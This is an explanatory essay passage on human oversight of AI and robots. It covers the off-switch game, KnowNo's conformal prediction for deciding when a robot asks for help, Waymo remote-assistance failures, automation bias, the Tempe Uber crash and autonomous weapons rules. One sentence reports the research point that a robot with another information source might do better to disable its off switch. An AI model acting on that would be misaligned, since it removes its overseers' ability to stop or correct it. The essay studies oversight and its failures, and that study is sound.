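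variance of U × responsiveness − |average of U| × chance that the person overrules the robot

The variance measures the robot's uncertainty. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to approve as the action gets better. If the person's answers don't depend on the action's value, responsiveness is zero and waiting can only do harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised both the bell curve and the model of human error as unrealistic, and worked out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human mistakes.

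The box needs neither assumption, because it has only two outcomes and the daughter can be wrong in only two ways. The original game has no penalty for asking, so the table adds a penalty of 1 per request to account for her time.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box | | 0 |
| Throws it out without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3 |
| Asks a perfect judge | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
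| Asks someone who approves 95% of good actions and 30% of bad ones | 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.30 × 60 − 1 | 5.75 |
| Asks someone who approves 95% of good actions and 90% of bad ones | 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.90 × 60 − 1 | 2.15 |

In the last row, asking is worse than acting alone. Asking is worthwhile only if the daughter approves fewer than about 76% of the bad actions. If the robot shows her only "Discard box 12?", she might approve 95% of good and bad actions alike, and asking is then worth 1.85. Being more careful wouldn't help her, because the request doesn't include the information she needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

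By the same calculation, a robot that can ask the better of the two fallible judges should leave the box if the chance that it is rubbish is below about 69%, throw it out if the chance is above about 96%, and ask in between. If the loss of the papers counted as 600 instead of 60, the upper limit would rise to about 99.6%. A robot that uses one confidence threshold for every box will therefore ask too often about unimportant papers, such as newspapers, or too seldom about important ones, such as wills.

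These results depend on several assumptions. The robot must be pursuing the family's interests, and its probabilities and values must be roughly right. The situation must not get worse while the robot waits. The daughter's error rates must stay the same however many boxes she has already judged, which is doubtful given the ways supervisors fail. Her answer must also be the robot's only source of information about what the family wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

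A designer could try to make a robot ask a person more often by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's reason to wait but lowered the value of its work, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### KnowNo

Estimating the value of an answer requires a number for every outcome, which few robots have. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model, which needs only examples of right answers. Such a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the robot can't safely use the model's stated probabilities to decide when to ask. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

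In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The method works as follows:

1. The language model receives a written description of the scene and the instruction, and produces four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, for a step not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter is that option's score.
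3. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the right option in a set of sample scenarios (400 in the experiments). Each sample gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. With N samples sorted from the lowest error score to the highest, the threshold q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
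5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose, and the person halts the robot if the right option is missing.

In symbols, where p(y) is the model's probability for option y:

set of plausible actions = all y with p(y) ≥ 1 − q

P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

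If there are 99 samples and the designer accepts a failure rate of 15%, the threshold is the 85th-lowest error score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. When the plastic bowl has a probability of 50% and the metal one 35%, the robot keeps both and asks. If the probabilities are 80% and 10%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

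The guarantee comes from ranking the new scenario's error score among those of the samples. If the scenario is of the same kind as the samples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has at least an 85% chance of being no higher than the 85th. This doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a worse model gets a higher q, which lets more options into the set and leads to more requests for help. With GPT-3.5, the robot asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each sample by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole job.

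In tests, the method ran on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and the other fetched and disposed of things in an office kitchen.

| Robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | How often it asked | Task completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 38% |
| Kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

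Help made a large difference, and KnowNo needed less of it than a simpler method tuned to plan equally well, which asked at 72% of the steps in the sorting task and in 81% of the kitchen trials. But a robot that asks in two thirds of its tasks still saves its owner little attention. The kitchen robot's plans met the target, but it completed 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, like the perfect judge in the off-switch game.

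### Later versions

Later researchers have worked on both problems. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tried to cut the number of requests, which grows as the target gets stricter. They retrained the language model with a penalty for leaving a rival action in the set. The penalty applies only when the set also contains the right action, so the training makes the model accurate before it makes the sets small. The retrained models asked for help less often than models trained in other ways.

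Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their software generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A second model compares these descriptions with the instruction to decide which options to keep, and "none of the above" is always one of the options it considers. If only one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and show it what to do, and it learns from the correction.

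In Yuan and colleagues' test with a real robot arm, the instruction sometimes didn't specify which of two bins a cup should go into. An earlier method without calibration succeeded in 50% of these unclear cases and chose a wrong movement in 40%. The new method succeeded in 65%, and in 80% after learning from corrections. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and Yuan and colleagues assume that the predicted results and the descriptions of them are correct.

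Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold by how often whole tasks fail. Their software estimates how far each movement would depart from an expert's. They run the robot through practice tasks at many thresholds and, among those with strong statistical evidence that failures stay below the limit, keep the one that produces the fewest requests. In simulation, this method met the limit in 11 of 12 settings.

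Their results show how much the timing of a request matters. Without help, a robot completed 63% of its tasks on average. With help at 49% of its decision points, it completed 72% when the software chose when to ask and 66% when the timing was random. The "expert" providing the help was another trained program, and nobody could supply corrections at half of a robot's decision points all day. On the longest tasks, the same robot asked for help at 66% of decision points and still completed only 43% of the tasks.

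### Changed conditions and moral problems

Conformal prediction works only if new scenarios resemble the samples. Suppose the kitchen robot moves to a house where the bowls are glass, and the language model classifies them as plastic with high confidence. The right option may then score below the threshold in most cases. A wrong option will often be the only one in the set, so the robot will act without asking, and it can end up making more mistakes while asking for help less often.

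A shift in conditions does no harm if it leaves the pattern of errors unchanged, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. For example, a robot that starts a little further from an obstacle may be just as reliable as before. Designers can also build in a margin, as in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), which adds the largest expected shift to the coverage target. To keep 85% coverage under a shift of up to 10 points, the designer calibrates for 95%. The robot then asks for help more often, even when conditions have not shifted, and the designer cannot know how large a margin an unforeseen shift would need. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of prediction models during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that on the tasks where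 conformal prediction failed catastrophically, the scores had moved far from those in the calibration data.

A robot's own actions and improvements can also change the conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption behind the guarantee is less plausible when one decision leads to the next. Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on new tasks each time their robot adds corrections to its memory, because the old one may no longer achieve the guaranteed success rate.

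Even in stable conditions, the guarantee is an average over all scenarios. A robot could meet an 85% target and still get every metal bowl wrong if metal bowls appear in only 5% of kitchens. The method sets no separate limit on failures that start fires.

The uncertainty score also does not detect moral problems by itself. It measures doubt about which action matches the labels, and the labels usually record what the user wanted. If the man's nephew tells the house-clearing robot to burn the will in the top drawer, the instruction is clear, so only one option stays in the set and the robot burns the will. It would ask first only if the people who labelled the samples had marked such actions as wrong and had included enough of them to affect the scores. A rule that requires consent before destroying legal documents would catch this case without any statistics. A sensible design therefore checks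 a fixed list of such rules first and uses uncertainty for whatever the list does not cover.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxis are the largest public test of robots that ask people for help. When a driverless car meets something it cannot resolve, it can contact a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene and answers. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo says the agents advise the car and do not drive it. An agent is in the loop for a decision if the car waits for the answer, but 70 people cannot watch 3,000 cars, so most of the driving happens without human supervision.

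In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked an agent in Michigan whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had asked the right question, but the answer made things worse. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars because they had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times, as reported in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

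Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators of self-driving vehicles, and all claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The industry relies on this safeguard, but the report says the bus incident casts doubt on it. The report also found that companies set their own limits on the delay between the car and the agent. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

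### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo explained the stoppages three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog, so some answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

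Such a backlog can form when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute and an agent is always free. If a power cut raises this to 170 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than two minutes. Like any fan-out figure, the average of 43 cars per agent is no longer workable when all the cars need help at once.

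Waymo's account is plausible, and the company admits that its own procedure contributed to the congestion. But the figure of 7,000 counts only successes. Waymo's post does not give the number of requests, the number of stuck cars or the length of the delays, so readers cannot work out how often the system failed. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, but provides no data to separate the effect of the dark signals from that of the stopped cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

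The company said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether that is safe depends on how often an agent's answer stopped a car from doing something wrong, a figure the post leaves out. If the agents nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the requests prevented very little for all the trouble they caused. If the agents corrected one car in fifty, fewer requests could mean more collisions.

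The penalty for making a request also changes during a surge. In the box of papers example, asking the better fallible judge beats acting alone only while that penalty is below 3.75. A car that doesn't account for the queue will keep asking long after the delay has become the greater danger, but if it stops asking because the queue is long, it loses its human check in the conditions its designers know least about. A person could answer once for many cars, for example by confirming that the power is out in a district and that cars may treat its signals as four-way stops until a set time. Cars could also pull over while there is still room.

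Neither remedy covers every junction in the district. Police officers directed traffic at some of them during the power cut, and the four-way-stop rule is wrong there. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems that included junctions under manual control, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. An approval for a whole district would need to exclude any junction where the car detects a person directing traffic, and the car would have to ask about each of those separately.

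## How supervisors fail and what reduces the failures

The Waymo agent who told a car that a school bus had no active signals was asked the right question but answered it incorrectly. Anyone can make such a mistake, but automation makes some mistakes more likely. Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the process, yet the operator has to do it after a long time without practice.

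Bainbridge's argument points to four failures. Attention declines when faults are rare, which mainly affects supervisors. The other three also affect approvers: people accept wrong recommendations, don't understand a situation they enter late, and lose skills they don't use. Her argument relies on earlier studies by others and includes no new data.

### Watching for rare faults

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, a later study of partially automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over half an hour of monotonous work. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly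 motivated person can't do this kind of monitoring, so an automatic alarm has to do it, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm stops working.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on why people miss more the longer they monitor something. They may become worse at telling a fault from normal operation, want more evidence before they report one, or stop looking. Psychologists still disagree about how much each contributes. In one experiment, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk. When these targets were rarer, people found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, as you would expect if they had become more reluctant to report.

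Even alert people can miss something because it is rare. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments that mixed a common target with a rare one, so that people were equally busy whichever they were looking for, and they still tended to miss the rare one. A drone supervisor who deals with low-battery warnings all day may therefore be alert and still miss a walker on the path.

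A more reliable robot can also have a worse supervisor, because reliability can make people complacent. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency from tiring attention: people who work with a system that fails once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance that it will fail at all.

An approver's attention is less likely to lapse, because each request calls for it. But when nearly every request is sound, the approver gets used to pressing the same button and may approve a rare bad request out of habit. People in visual search experiments form a similar habit when the target is nearly always absent. Letting them correct an answer reduced their misses, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found only a marginal benefit when the search was hard.

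### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice, as when an approver consents to a bad lift. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them, as when a supervisor relies on an alert that never comes.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

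| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This shows that an expert's approval may give little protection, although the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it would be wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a later simulation with similar results. Correct advice improved the diagnoses of the 223 health professionals who took part, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than their baseline.

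The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in which people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained nearly as much from good advice (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from bad advice (9.6 points). If those effects held in practice, advice would raise students' average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 42% of the time. So a machine can make people more accurate on average while making them worse at catching its mistakes, and catching mistakes is often the reason for having an overseer.

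People sometimes accept output for reasons other than trust. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the task bored them. Some of this was a sensible use of limited attention, but some participants didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking properly. They could also keep interacting with the AI without thinking about its content, so a long record of clicks and replies is poor evidence of oversight.

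Even accurate advice can worsen a decision. In Green and Chen's experiments, members of the public made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans. Risk scores made their predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk compared with other aims, which offset the benefit. Similarly, an approver who sees a robot's collision estimate in large red type could refuse a worthwhile action because the display shows its risk but not what it would achieve.

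### When explanations help

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles seem to contradict this, because the detailed display helped there.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers counted all decisions or only those where the machine was wrong. In the vehicle experiments, accuracy rose because people accepted more correct advice, not because they caught more mistakes. If software is right four times in five, a rise of 4 percentage points in the acceptance of correct advice adds about 3 points to overall accuracy by itself. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy across all decisions but bring no benefit, or do some harm, when the machine is wrong.

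It also matters whether people can check the explanation against evidence, because automation bias grows as an output becomes harder to verify. This is another reason for the rescue robot to attach its recording of the tapping. If the explanation comes from the same mistaken reading as the advice, it makes the mistake more convincing.

### Arriving late, out of practice

Bainbridge noticed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over from a machine without warning has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. The same is true of an approver who gets a request on her phone about a building she has not thought about all day.

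In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots never worked out what was happening, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument showed the water level directly, and the indirect reading misled them. Both crews had minutes to respond, so more time is not enough if the display leaves people to guess what is happening.

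Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is too late to fix. Bainbridge warned that it may compensate for a growing problem, so that the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate, and she advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. For example, a drone that leans harder and harder into the wind to hold its position would hide the problem unless it also showed how much thrust it had left.

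The fourth failure is loss of skill, which develops over months or years. Skilled plant operators bring a process smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who only monitors will gradually become a beginner again. Mental skills fade too, because people retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. She suspected that the automation of her day worked partly because the people monitoring it had once done the job by hand, which the next generation would not have done.

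More recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, in a skill the doctors were still using. Approvers and supervisors can both lose judgement in this way, and a supervisor who must take the controls can also lose manual skill.

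### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one employee sat at the wheel to monitor it and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and driver did |
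|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept going at 44 mph. The driver had just looked down. |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, switching several times | At 3.9 s, the car came out of a bend and Herzberg was in plain view |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first still and then travelling along the next lane | No change |
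| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The car held back its brakes for one second and gave no alert |
| About 1 | The same | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | The same | The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The same | The driver began to steer, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

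The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

The driver received none of this information. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. She began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, probably too soon to have been reacting to the sound. The repeated changes in how the software classified the object would alone have been a useful warning, since they meant that something was ahead and the software could not identify it.

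Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake hard. If not, it would only slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber relied on the driver to deal with such emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking in self-driving mode, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands.

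About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Companies such as GM's Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). A new tablet had simplified the second person's job of noting unusual events, but the remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use it. Managers seldom checked the video from cameras facing the drivers. Even so, in less than a year they had found 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones.

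The driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Phone records show that a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. On the lap before Herzberg died, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the death occurred. Nothing happened that time, and a lapse without consequences makes the next one easier.

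The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. By the time test, the driver had a real veto but little time to use it. The agency named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which makes a lapse of this kind a foreseeable result of the job Uber had designed.

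### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for something they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish suggests that crumple zones form most easily straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes. After Three Mile Island, early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had given the operators misleading information and managers had ignored problems with the pipes for weeks. After the Air France crash, American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that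 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about those accidents only after months of investigation had traced them to the software, so the technicians mostly escaped blame.

Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that her only job had been to watch the road. The defence said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of time.

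Chiodo and colleagues call the outcome scapegoating, but it only partly fits Elish's description of a crumple zone. The Air France pilots were trying to do their job, whereas the Tempe driver looked away for long periods and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She deserved some of the blame, but she also took blame that belonged to the engineers and managers who had removed the automatic braking, the second employee and most of the checks on drivers, none of whom were prosecuted.

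### What the remedies achieve

**Breaks** have some of the best evidence. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in attention. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and slow responses. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a law that only asks overseers to remember automation bias may not help much either. Shorter shifts help only if they are very short. After the crash, Uber limited its drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, but attention usually declines within half an hour. Breaks also don't prevent deliberate distraction, such as watching television.

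**Planted test cases** should help because they make faults less rare and let managers give people feedback on how they are doing. Feedback also reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. But people who expect more faults also raise more false alarms, and practice on one kind of fault may make them more likely to miss a rarer kind. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. It is safer to insert recorded cases into an approver's queue and reveal that each was a test straight after the approver answers. This is harder to do with a supervisor, because a fake walker on the screen could make them stop a real drone over a river.

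**Recording their own judgement first** gives approvers something to compare with the machine's advice. The people in the X-ray experiment did this, and wrong advice harmed their performance far less than it harmed that of the radiologists reading mammograms. But the two studies used different tasks and readers, so recording a judgement first may not explain the difference. It also takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. A supervisor with eight seconds to stop a drone has no time to record a judgement first.

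**Showing disagreement** means telling overseers when their judgement differs from the machine's or from another benchmark. The X-ray experiment in effect tested this too, since people saw the AI's answer after giving their own. Seeing a different answer helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. A display that shows only "you disagree with the system" therefore encourages people to defer to the system. It should instead prompt both the person and the machine to recheck the evidence. A benchmark trained on the same data as the robot may also repeat the robot's mistake.

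**Independent sensors** have the most impressive results. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own safety system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, without help from the driver. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours the system. But when a British research centre re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

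**A second overseer** should in theory help more than anyone has shown. If each person misses one danger in five, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in 25. But two people who trust the same software and have watched it work all evening do not fail independently. The second person may also have other duties. Uber's original second employee annotated events on a laptop, so was not watching the road full-time either. The NTSB still thought that cutting this position had removed a safeguard, partly because a colleague in the next seat reminds the driver to do the job. It did not estimate how many crashes a second person would prevent.

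Uber also installed cameras that alert drivers when they look away for several seconds. The Tempe driver looked down for three seconds or more seven times in the three minutes before the crash, so an alert set at three seconds would have sounded repeatedly before the final lapse and might have changed her behaviour. It would have helped less during the final lapse, because it would have sounded about three seconds before the impact and the car needed about two seconds to stop. She would have had roughly one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake.

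To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge proposed that they control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impossible. The simulator should teach general ways of diagnosing trouble, because it cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least experience. It is hard to justify that spending to an employer who bought the robot to save on labour.

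### Can oversight make things worse?

Some critics think that a person on the loop often does more harm than good, because everyone else relaxes. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that policymakers use the phrase in a way that moves people further from the machines. They contrast today's supervisors with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of nuclear attack was a false alarm. Petrov had 30 minutes and understood the system's limits, whereas a supervisor today may have milliseconds, a delayed connection and no way to question the software.

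Their essay is an opinion piece with no measurements, and many robots give people far longer than milliseconds to respond. But the Tempe crash is a concrete example of their worry. Uber's engineers could limit the car's automatic braking because there was a driver to rely on, and the design would have been much harder to defend without one. In effect, the company replaced a safeguard that would probably have worked with a person who spent a third of the drive looking down.

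Baum and Laux would answer that this was never human oversight in their narrow sense, which requires someone prepared and able to intervene. They would attribute the false assurance to treating a person's mere presence as oversight, and their remedy would be better oversight. This reply is correct, but their definition doesn't stop a company from making an unprepared person the supervisor and calling it human oversight.

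A stricter rule would let a person replace a safeguard only if tests show that the person does the job at least as well. Uber's later changes suggest that following this rule was feasible. Within nine months of the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency, arranged with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority, and stopped holding back the brakes. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. It also put the second person back in the car.

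## Weapons that select or engage targets

People supervised automatic weapons decades before Uber employees supervised self-driving cars, because some attacks arrive too fast for anyone to approve a response. Armed forces also have many weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen. Weapons of both kinds have killed the wrong people while trained crews were on duty.

### Choosing a target and supervising a defence

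Suppose an operator is looking for tanks with an armed drone. The drone sends back video, its software draws boxes around vehicles, and the operator selects one and orders an attack. She is in the loop for the choice of target because, if she does nothing, the drone circles until its battery runs low and attacks nothing.

A warship under missile attack can't wait for a person to authorise each shot. Several navies use guns such as the American Phalanx, which has its own radar and can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The crew switches the gun to automatic when they expect an attack. It then fires at anything that fits the programmed definition of a threat unless somebody stops it, so the crew is on the loop.

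Suppose the radar detects a missile 9 km away, travelling at 300 m/s, and the gun has to open fire when the missile is 1.8 km away. The missile covers the 7.2 km between those points in 24 seconds, so the crew has at most 24 seconds to veto firing. For a missile three times as fast, the crew has at most 8 seconds.

| | Drone that attacks a chosen tank | Gun that defends a ship |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | Video of the vehicle and what is around it | A symbol on a radar screen, with speed, height and direction |
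| What silence means | No attack | The gun fires |
| Time to object | Until the operator gives the order, and sometimes until impact | 8 to 24 seconds in this example |

An operator's role can change after launch. Many missiles are "fire and forget": they find their own way to the target and take no further orders. If an operator fires one at a tank and a bus stops beside it ten seconds later, she can't call the missile back. She was in the loop when she selected the target but is out of it during the flight. A camera and an abort command would keep her on the loop until shortly before impact, provided nobody jams the radio link.

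The gun's crew make their most important decision when they switch on the automatic mode. If they switch it on only when no friendly aircraft are near, they prevent mistakes they would have little chance of catching in 8 seconds.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules for both kinds of weapon are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The first version dates from 2012. Paul Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, who led the group that drafted it, describes the 2023 text as the first major update. It defines three categories:

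- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once somebody has activated it.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

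*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to human-in-the-loop control and operator-supervised weapons to human-on-the-loop control. The match isn't perfect. A missile that searches for its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that make it likely to have only the selected targets in view. If the same missile flies towards a road full of other vehicles, it may pick one that nobody selected. Its category therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how it works.

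The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that a supervisor be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, but sets no specific time limit. A supervisor can still stop a gun in time after it has fired a few unnecessary rounds into an empty sea. When a missile battery targets a friendly aircraft, the first shot may already do unacceptable damage, so the supervisor has to veto it before launch.

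The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva weapons talks, the US government explained that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission, and that judgement over the use of force is different from manual control of a weapon. On that reading, a captain who switches on the ship's gun after checking that the area is clear may have exercised enough judgement, even though nobody approves individual shots. This flexibility is sensible because requiring approval for every shot could make the gun too slow to protect the ship. But without a defined standard, it is very hard to show that a weapon allows too little judgement.

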